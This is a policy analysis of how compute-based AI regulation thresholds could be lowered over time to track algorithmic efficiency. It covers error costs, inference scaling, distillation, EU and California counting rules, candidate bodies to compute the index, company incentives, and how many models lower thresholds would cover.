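The regulator should therefore set the threshold so that the chance of the correct one being lower is b/(a + b). If missing dangerous models is nine times as bad as the opposite error, that chance should be 10%.

The table applies this to a 10^26 threshold after five years. It approximates the 5-to-14-month interval as a bell curve in log10, centred on the 8-month estimate with a typical error of 0.6.

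| Cost of too high : cost of too low | Best threshold after five years (FLOP) | Equivalent yearly cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.0× |
| 1 : 3 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.3× |
| 1 : 1 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2.8× |
| 3 : 1 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3.4× |
| 9 : 1 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 4.0× |

On this estimate, halving the threshold every year is the best choice only for somebody who thinks burdening harmless models is nine times as bad as missing dangerous ones, so it is not a neutral compromise. The best cut moves further from the central estimate as the uncertainty grows. If the typical error were twice as large, the best threshold at this 9:1 weighting would be about 34× below the central estimate instead of 6×.

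A simpler way to be cautious is to cut by one end of the interval every year. If the central estimate is right, cutting by the slow end leaves the threshold 9× too high after five years, and cutting by the fast end leaves it 23× too low. Using the fast end makes sense only if missing dangerous models is about 39 times as bad as the opposite error and the estimation error is fully shared across years. If yearly errors were independent, the five-year interval would span about 11× instead of 200×, and the same rule would be far too strict. It is better to estimate the five-year total and apply a single margin to it.

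*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. On this forecast, a threshold set at 10^25 when it should have been 10^26 would cover only a little over twice as many models as intended. The forecast is from April 2025 and may overestimate how much compute developers use. It also can't simply be extended to lower thresholds, because far more people can afford small runs.

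The harm from each misclassified model depends on what the law requires. If the threshold only triggers further scrutiny, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends, and regulators can quickly release harmless models from further duties, setting it too low does little harm, and a cut larger than the central estimate is justified. Where officials can also designate models below the threshold, as in the EU, setting it too high does less harm, so the cut can stay closer to the central estimate.

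Under a ban, a threshold that is too low forbids useful models, and one that is too high may permit irreversible harm. People who agree about the rate of algorithmic progress could still want thresholds that differ by a factor of 100, because they disagree about how bad each mistake is. A more accurate index of progress would not settle that disagreement.

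## What does an index of training efficiency leave out?

An agency that measured training efficiency perfectly could still set the threshold wrong, because developers have other ways to make models more capable. They can use better data, train further after the main run, train on a stronger model's outputs, or use more computation each time the model answers. A well-built index can include everything that happens during training, but not the computation used to run the model afterward, because that depends on who runs it and how much they use.

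### Data, later training and distillation

Developers who remove duplicates and discard poor documents can train on less text, which takes fewer operations. Better public data accounted for the 12× gain that Patel and Han measured. An index leaves out such gains if it retrains every year's methods on the same text, but includes them if it compares finished models that were each trained on their own data.

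Neither kind of index shows what the training data are about. Adding a lot of virology to the training text might barely change a model's general scores while making it much more dangerous. The 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total.

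Post-training used to add little to the total compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model, apart from a small robotics one, whose post-training used more than about 14% as much compute as its pretraining. A year later, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4 (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). An index based on loss misses much of what post-training adds, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed.

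Developers can also improve a model long after the law has classified it. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for post-training methods that haven't been invented yet. This would lower the threshold once, for instance from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, rather than speed up the yearly cuts. They doubt that post-training could improve a model as much as several generations of growth in compute would.

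In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" that has already been trained, so it gains ability with little additional compute. Hooker's examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B in 2024 with 4.5% as many parameters, though distillation explains only part of the difference because BLOOM was an older model. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, 6× a year, leaves out distilled models, so a threshold tied to it doesn't account for distillation.

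### More computation for each answer

Running a trained model is called inference. A user can use more compute for it by letting the model reason at length, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This can improve results without any more training compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. According to Ord, its finished network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves immediately and 5,185 when it first searched through possible continuations. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

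Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. The paper offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above the American threshold, though the model's training used a hundredth of that threshold.

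The rule is rough. It rests on research suggesting that ten times more inference compute helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute, so the same model could count as about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Many techniques for using more inference compute also stop helping after a few orders of magnitude. But developers are working to remove those limits, and OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

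Existing thresholds do not account for any of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

Inference can also distort the index. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, the newer one needed an eleventh of the training compute but wrote about seven times as much text during the test. Suppose that without its long reasoning it would have written as much as the older model. Ord's rule equates the extra inference with about a 4× increase in training compute, which leaves 2.8× for better training. The annual efficiency gain is then about 5× instead of 47×. The larger figure is the relevant one for an agency that cares about what people can do with a model trained with little compute. But if the agency uses that figure and then lowers the threshold further to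 allow for inference, it counts the gain from inference twice.

### Could a faster cut compensate?

A low enough threshold would cover any model that extra inference could make dangerous. The table applies Ord's rule to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, before any reduction for gains in training efficiency.

| Extra inference | Equivalent gain in training compute | Threshold needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
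| 10× | 5× | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 100× | 25× | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000× | 126× | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| 10,000× | 631× | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 100,000× | 3,162× | 3.2 × 10^22 |

A faster yearly cut would be right only while the amount of inference that models can use keeps growing. If training efficiency triples in a year and a tenfold growth in usable inference adds another factor of 5, the threshold should fall by 15×. If usable inference stops growing, the cut should go back to 3×. An agency that wrote 15× into a schedule would set the threshold five times too low after one year without that growth and 25 times too low after two.

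Even if it falls at the right rate, a training compute threshold doesn't distinguish models that will be run at great expense from those that won't. One copy of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might answer routine customer questions, while another uses 100,000 times as much inference compute on each of a few hard problems. If a routine answer costs one cent, each hard problem costs $1,000, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP would cover both copies, along with every model of similar size that nobody will ever run that way.

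The expense of extra inference limits the harm it can do. With a fixed number of chips, using 100 times more compute on each task means working on a hundredth as many tasks at once. Extra inference is therefore most useful to someone who needs a few very good answers. Ord's example is help with chemical or biological weapons. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, considers whether a single $100,000 query could be so much better than a $100 one that it solves open research problems, and leaves the question open. If such a query can't do that, a threshold that ignores inference misses less than the table suggests.

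A law could instead count inference toward the total. Ord objects that the law would then regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights also couldn't know the total, since other people run the copies.

Ord's alternative would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that were post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would spare small models that can't benefit from it. But if nearly every developer adds reasoning training, the lower threshold becomes the only one that matters, and regulators still couldn't tell from it who plans to use inference heavily.

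By October 2025 Ord had softened the conclusion, saying that governments need not abandon compute thresholds. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute. This is a good argument for a threshold meant to find the most capable current models, but a weaker one for a threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because a small model can reach that level with extra inference even as the most capable models move further ahead.

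Testing models with a large inference budget and letting officials designate the dangerous ones would serve that aim better than lowering the threshold faster. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act would allow a shift toward thresholds based on ability, while SB 53 would not.

### Matching the index to the counting rule

An index can also go wrong by covering different stages of training than the law counts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, counts later training and other material modifications as well as the original run.

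Suppose a reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train on the starting date, nearly all of it in pretraining. Two years later, a developer matches its performance with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The pretraining compute needed has fallen by a factor of 10, but the total has fallen only by a factor of 5.

| What the law counts | What the index covers | New threshold (FLOP) | The new model's count (FLOP) | Result |
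|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | All stages | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Correct |
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | Correct |
| All stages | Pretraining | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Threshold 2× too low |
| Pretraining | All stages | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | Threshold 2× too high |

An index based on loss could make the opposite error under California's rule. If better pretraining methods account for only 4× of the tenfold fall, and greater use of reinforcement learning accounts for the rest, the index would record 4× and set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^25. A model with a count of 2 × 10^25 would then fall outside the rule.

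Counting only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended, is simpler and works in the second row, but a developer could now get around the threshold by moving compute into reinforcement learning. Counting every stage prevents this but treats all operations alike, and Ord argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining. A developer who uses a lot of compute on inefficient reinforcement learning could therefore cross the threshold with a fairly weak model.

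The EU counts more computation as training than California does. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that the EU's 10^25 threshold might miss reasoning models unless regulators read "cumulative" compute very broadly. The Commission's guidelines that July took a broad view of training, counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

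Distillation widens the difference between the EU and California compute counts. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that developers must include the original model's compute when working out whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. Suppose the same rule applies to the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a student on the outputs of a teacher that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's count would be 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU. In California it appears to be 10^24 FLOP, because SB 53 doesn't mention a teacher's compute.

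The two laws would therefore need different indexes even if they aimed at the same ability. California's index should count a distilled student model as a large gain in efficiency, while the EU's should record no gain. The European rule is safer because distilling a model doesn't exempt it from the law, but it is harder to apply when the teacher model belongs to another company that keeps the teacher's training compute secret.

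### Hooker's criticism and the reply

Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On one public leaderboard, the best small models (up to 13 billion parameters) went from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also thinks researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but many practical abilities improve irregularly. She notes that neither the EU nor the US explained why it chose its threshold.

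Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure risk accurately, because it is only a first filter and later tests should decide which safety measures a developer needs. They compare it to the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold, which testing can release from further duties, than for dangerous models below it, which never reach the tests. *Transformer's Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a GPT-4-era defence of thresholds, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is less reassuring given McCandlish's disclosure that models below 10^26 FLOP have advanced the frontier.

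Indexing answers only part of Hooker's criticism. Lowering the threshold as methods improve accounts for small models getting better over time, but not for differences between models trained in the same year. On the ability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a model 0.3 units better than is typical for its compute performs as if it had used 6× more, yet a common threshold treats it like any other model trained with the same compute. Indexing also keeps the original threshold as its starting point, so if 10^26 was a poor choice in 2023, even an accurate index would carry that error forward.

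Hooker recommends a different moving threshold, one that selects the top 5–10% of each year's models using several measures besides compute. Even so, she says that dynamic compute thresholds "will not resolve all these limitations". *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because following a fixed level of ability gets harder as algorithms improve. A regulator could do this without estimating algorithmic progress. But a model that ranked first two years ago could drop off the list just as it became cheap enough for many more people to reproduce. A threshold tied to a fixed level of ability is meant to catch those copies.

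## Who should compute the index, and from what data?

A re-estimated index needs a keeper, meaning a body that collects the data, computes each year's figure and answers for it when companies object. The keeper would need:

- training compute and test results for recent models, including models well below the current threshold;
- the means to run its own experiments;
- statistical skill;
- independence from the companies the law covers and from officials who want a particular answer;
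- legal standing, so that its figure changes the threshold everyone else must follow.

No existing body has all of these. The EU's AI Office comes closest, mainly because it can make companies hand over their data.

### Estimating compute from outside

Few developers publish how much compute they used for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. Erben and colleagues describe two methods in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the share of the rated speed the chips actually reached. The parameter-based method uses the model's size and the amount of text it trained on.

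Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 20,000 A100 chips for 90 days. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips could perform 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at their rated speed, and at 40% of that speed they would perform 1.9 × 10^25. The company knows all these numbers, but an outsider usually has to guess some of them, and a guess of 7.5 trillion tokens would halve the first result.

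Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers guessed some inputs. That is accurate enough to tell a 10^24 FLOP run from a 10^26 FLOP run, but poor for a yearly index. If efficiency tripled in a year, the index would show 6× if the compute estimate for the newer model were half the true value, and 1.5× if it were double the true value.

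A regulator can also estimate a model's compute from its test scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a way to catch undeclared training runs. The keeper of an index couldn't use these estimates, because making them requires assuming that the model is about as efficient as others, and efficiency is what the index is supposed to measure.

Which models the index includes can matter more than how accurate each estimate is. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Whoever computes the index could defend either sample, but the resulting thresholds would differ by a factor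 of about 160.

### Reports, disclosures and replication

Compulsory confidential reporting would give the index's keeper the best data. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the compute and time that training took, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. The duty also covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which matters because models that reach an old ability with less compute will often be below that threshold.

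Officials would still have to check what companies told them. Erben and colleagues would require each company to report two compute totals, one based on hardware and one on parameters, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test would miss smaller lies, and a company could make two false totals agree. Cloud providers' records are a better check, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

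Voluntary disclosure costs the government almost nothing, but companies choose what to disclose. Neither McCandlish's post nor OpenAI's loss record contains enough to calculate A(t).

The index's keeper could replicate results independently by training models itself with published methods. This needs no company's cooperation, but it is expensive. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a single training run just above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues call experiments at the scale of leading models prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could set aside money for targeted ablation studies instead.

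Replication also misses secret methods. Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary and shared techniques were equally important in reducing the compute needed for a fixed score. For example, if each accounts for half of the 50-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, each cuts the compute needed about 7-fold. An index based on public methods would include only the shared 7-fold reduction, so the threshold would be about seven times too high for companies that also had the secret methods.

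Confidential reports avoid this problem, because the keeper needs to know only how much compute a model took and how well it performs, not the company's method. The main figure should therefore come from these reports, with small replications to check whether it is plausible. The data might still miss efficient models that companies use only internally, because the EU's duties concern models on the European market.

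### The candidates

| Candidate | Data | Own experiments | Statistical skill | Independence | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements | Evaluations, on a small budget | Good | Weak | None for this purpose |
| EU AI Office, JRC and scientific panel | Compulsory | Limited | Good | Fair | Strong, through the Commission |
| California's Department of Technology | Public comments | None described | Unproven | Fair | Advice only |
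| Epoch AI | Public information and estimates | Small | Strong | Fair | None |
| Treaty body | Inspectors' access | Possible | Not yet built | Depends on member states | Strong |
| Panel combining several estimates | Whatever its sources have | None | Good | Good, with conflict rules | Depends on the law |

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation update the federal definition. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement laboratory, which puts it close to experts in measurement. NIST's page for the centre under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Its duties also include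 guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which might make other countries reluctant to adopt its figures.

The centre is in worse shape than its mandate suggests. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

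The centre has also lost influence over thresholds. A *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes a June executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to decide, through a classified benchmarking process, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". That may suit a government that wants to know which models can attack its networks, but companies could not check a classified index or plan around it.

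NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Representative Obernolte has said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even that would buy only about one and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP at the 2024 prices. Whatever its budget, the centre would be independent only if Congress protected its director from dismissal and guaranteed its right to publish.

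The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the office has been able to compel companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models.

The JRC could do much of the calculation. It managed 15 outside experts who advised on the rules for general-purpose models. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining tests such as MMLU-Pro and the coding test HumanEval into one weighted measure, and having the enforcement authority choose a reference model. An index would also need compute figures for each model, which the AI Office can demand.

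The EU's scientific panel on AI could then review the result. Its 60 members have specialties that include compute measurement, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The panel can also request information itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

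The main weakness is that the AI Office would be computing an index that affects its own workload. Each cut in the threshold adds models that it has to assess, so an overstretched office has a reason to prefer an index that shows slow progress. Erben and colleagues list assessment capacity among the reasons for adjusting the threshold, and they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Capacity is a fair consideration for whoever sets the threshold, but it should not influence the measurement of progress. Having the JRC compute the index would partly separate the two jobs, although both bodies belong to the Commission.

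California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and it has no obvious source of data for an index. On its input form, the department tells contributors to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and it may publish every response with the sender's name, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. No company would submit its training totals that way. The department could at least publish an index in its yearly report, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* schedules as far ahead as 2039. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would have been more suitable because it was to be independent of the department, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

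**Epoch AI**, a nonprofit, has the best published record. It maintains the compute estimates that many other researchers use, and its staff produced several of the main estimates of algorithmic progress. Its *What is Epoch* describes an "open-source intelligence program" that tracks models, hardware and supercomputers, partly as a public good and partly as a paid service.

Epoch AI can't force anyone to disclose information, and it depends heavily on donors. Its *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, more than twice the US centre's annual budget, though the grant may cover several years. A separate $600,000 for compute would buy about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at the 2024 prices, enough for many small experiments but not for a run near either threshold. A legislature that wrote Epoch AI's figures directly into law would give public power to a private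 group. An agency could avoid this by reviewing each figure and formally adopting it.

**A treaty body.** The technical body proposed in MIRI's draft agreement doesn't exist, but it would have the best access of any candidate because it would monitor training runs. However, it would have little to observe above the level of the ban, and the American and Chinese vetoes would limit its independence.

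A panel could combine several published estimates by taking their median. If three teams estimate 3×, 6× and 16×, the median is 6× and the geometric mean is 6.6×. If an error turns the 16× into 160×, the median stays at 6× while the geometric mean rises to 14×. The median therefore protects against one bad or dishonest estimate, but not against errors that the teams share. Shared errors are a risk because several of the published estimates take their compute figures from the same Epoch AI database.

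For now, the most workable arrangement is in the EU, where the AI Office would collect the data, the JRC would compute the index, the scientific panel would review it, and the Commission would adopt the threshold. Epoch AI could publish its own figure from public data. A large gap between the two figures would give outsiders a reason to ask questions, though it would not prove that either was wrong.

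### Who gains from a slow index

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company plans a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for next year. If the index shows 2× progress, the threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 and the law does not cover the run. If the index shows 3×, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 and the law covers it. The company therefore benefits from any figure below 2.5×, because the threshold then stays above its planned run.

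A company could slow the index by delaying its most efficient model until after the data deadline, or by making the model underperform on the tests. Overstating the model's compute would also slow the index, but might push the model itself over the threshold. Understating compute would speed the index up. A company that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 2 × 10^25 makes its training look twice as efficient as it is, which tends to lower the threshold for everybody and so gives rivals a reason to report the fraud.

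A company whose models are all far above the threshold is already subject to the rules, so an index that lowers the threshold quickly adds little to its burden. The company may benefit if the lower threshold brings rivals that train more efficiently under the same rules. Those rivals gain the most from an index that lowers the threshold slowly, because they can build equally capable models below it for longer. Companies don't always act on these incentives, though. Anthropic, for example, has supported a lower threshold.

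Developers differ enough in efficiency to make these conflicts serious. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. They calculate compute only from model size and the amount of training text, leaving out any compute used for teacher models. That omission may explain part of Microsoft's lead.

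Efficiency also varies widely within a company. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. A company that could choose which models to report could therefore move the index substantially without reporting anything false. The keeper of the index should require data on every model above some minimum size.

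### Would indexing discourage publication?

Under an index, a company that publishes a more efficient method helps to lower its own threshold, which could discourage it from publishing. Nobody has run such an index, so there is no direct evidence about how companies would respond. The effect is probably small for the leading companies, which already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. It is probably also small for academics, who publish for credit and mostly train models far below any threshold.

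Companies that release open models are the most likely to change their behaviour. They want people to use their models, so they would probably keep releasing them but stop disclosing how much compute they used for training. That would make public estimates like Epoch AI's less reliable but do little harm to research.

A reproduction-cost rule is a much stronger deterrent to publishing than an index that averages many models, because a single paper can change the threshold tenfold under that rule but hardly affects an average. Compulsory confidential reporting weakens the deterrent under either rule, because an efficient model enters the data whether or not its developer publishes anything.

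But publishing the index can reveal how much compute a developer used. Suppose the reference model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, only one new model matched it this year, and the index keeper announces progress of 8×. Anyone can work out that the new model took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Statistical offices handle this problem by withholding figures based on too few respondents. An AI index could combine results from several companies and several levels of ability, but at the highest levels there may be too few developers to hide any one developer's total.

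### Rules for publishing the index

The body that computes an efficiency index could follow the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' practices for consumer-price statistics, which are well suited to a figure on which other people's obligations depend. The Bureau publishes its methods, announces its release dates well in advance and keeps individual businesses' answers confidential.

The body that computes the index should publish its full method and code before collecting the year's data, so that nobody can choose a formula after seeing the results. When it has to change a test or a formula, it should compute one year's figure with both the old and new versions and publish both results.

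A fixed publication date for the index stops officials from delaying an awkward number. It also lets companies hold back an efficient model until after that date, but the model would enter the next edition, so publishing twice a year would limit the delay to about six months. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The two approaches are compatible if the index keeps to its schedule and a separate authority can lower thresholds in an emergency.

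The revision policy should let the keeper correct the index whenever it finds a mistake, but leave the legal threshold unchanged until the next scheduled change. The policy would need to define in advance any exception for gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point.

Outside reviewers would need access to the confidential data, and ideally a second team would recompute the figure from scratch. Finding reviewers without conflicts of interest may be hard in such a small field. *Trust but Verify*, the November report on implementing SB 53, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. A waiting period before reviewers could join a company covered by the law would help, but it would deter some good candidates.

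Each release should include a margin of error, for example a best estimate of 6× with an 80% interval of 3× to 12×. The law should specify which point in the interval determines the threshold. Otherwise the keeper of the index could pick the fast or the slow end and so decide how much caution to apply, a political choice it has no mandate to make.

Disputes would mostly concern a company's data or its status. Before each release of the index, a company could have thirty days to correct its own figures, with evidence. It could object to the method only between releases. A challenge would not suspend the published threshold, since otherwise any company could delay a lower threshold by filing one.

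Disputes about status are harder to avoid, because honest calculations differ. Under a 10^25 FLOP threshold, the same model could fall below the line with a parameter-based total of 9 × 10^24 and above it with a hardware-based total of 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of error and mainly recommend the hardware-based method, which doesn't require companies to reveal their designs or datasets. They would accept averages for a whole cluster, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips something fails about every half hour and a log for each chip would be unmanageable. The law should specify which method counts, so that a company near the threshold can't choose the lower result.

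## How low can the threshold go before it stops working?

If a threshold keeps falling, it will eventually cover training runs that many people can afford and that inspectors will struggle to find. The table shows a threshold falling from 10^26 FLOP. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates and assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, a trend reported in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The chip counts assume that Nvidia H100s run for 90 days at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

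| Threshold (FLOP) | Years to reach it at 2× | At 3× | At 6× | Computing cost in 2026 | H100s for 90 days | Model near this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $41 million | 32,000 | Claude Fable 5.0 (3 × 10^26, a guess) |
| 10^25 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | $4.1 million | 3,200 | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) |
| 10^24 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | $410,000 | 320 | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) |
| 10^23 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 | $41,000 | 32 | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) |
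| 10^22 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | $4,100 | 3 | Small research models |

These costs are rough and leave out staff, experiments and failed runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, more than twice the estimate here.

In April 2025, about two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about 30 with more than 10^25. The developers of these models are mostly the largest AI companies and well-funded newcomers such as xAI and Mistral. At 10^24, developers include the makers of strong open models, such as DeepSeek. A start-up or university department could pay for a 10^23 run out of an ordinary budget, and a determined enthusiast could manage a 10^22 run.

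Ordinary research is also using more compute, which brings it closer to the threshold. Barnett estimates that the compute used for a typical published improvement in pretraining grows about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median paper would use a total of 10^24 FLOP across several experiments by 2028.

### How many models a falling threshold adds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

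They start with total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assume each year's largest run uses 5% to 50% of that training compute. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions found in Epoch AI's database for 2017 to 2023, and they repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

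Those proportions determine how many models a falling threshold covers. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive about ten times as much compute in total as models in the next tenfold band down. But each of the smaller models needs about a tenth as much, so each band contains about the same number of new models, roughly 15 a year in the forecast.

A law therefore covers about 15 new models a year for every factor of ten between its threshold and the largest training run. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, that gap widens by 0.6 factors of ten annually, and a fixed threshold covers about 9 more new models each year than the year before. If the threshold also falls threefold a year, the gap widens by almost 1.1 factors of ten, and the annual increase is about 16 models. If both thresholds start at a tenth of the largest run, then after four years the fixed one covers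 about 51 new models a year and the falling one about 80.

The true number is probably higher at low thresholds, because the database lists only notable models. A model qualifies if it cost over $1 million to train, has over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, set a record, or has clear historical importance. Most $41,000 runs meet none of these conditions. To correct for this, Kumar and Manning also tried giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. In their most extreme case, each tenfold band contains about three times as many models as the band above it. The third tenfold cut would then add over 30 times as many models as the top band contains.

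Kumar and Manning's forecast may be too high at the highest thresholds, because its median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 predates McCandlish's disclosure about Claude. Their main check is that their intervals contain the real counts for 2020 to 2023, but this check is weak because they used data from the same years to build the forecast. Some developers also release models only in China, so no single law would cover every model in the count.

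### Who bears the burden

Covering more models matters more if the duties are expensive. Anthropic's June framework, which recommends a 10^25 threshold, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator and protect their models from theft by outsiders and insiders. Most of this would cost a small company at least as much as a large one.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the leading models, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and favour richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had warned that a draft bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s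 *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The reply is that small developers would be exempt. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to companies that also meet its test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft bill translates the same framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft kept the revenue and spending tests, a start-up that trained a 10^25 FLOP model would have no obligations under it. The gap Sacks described is also narrower for Claude, since most of this year's models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

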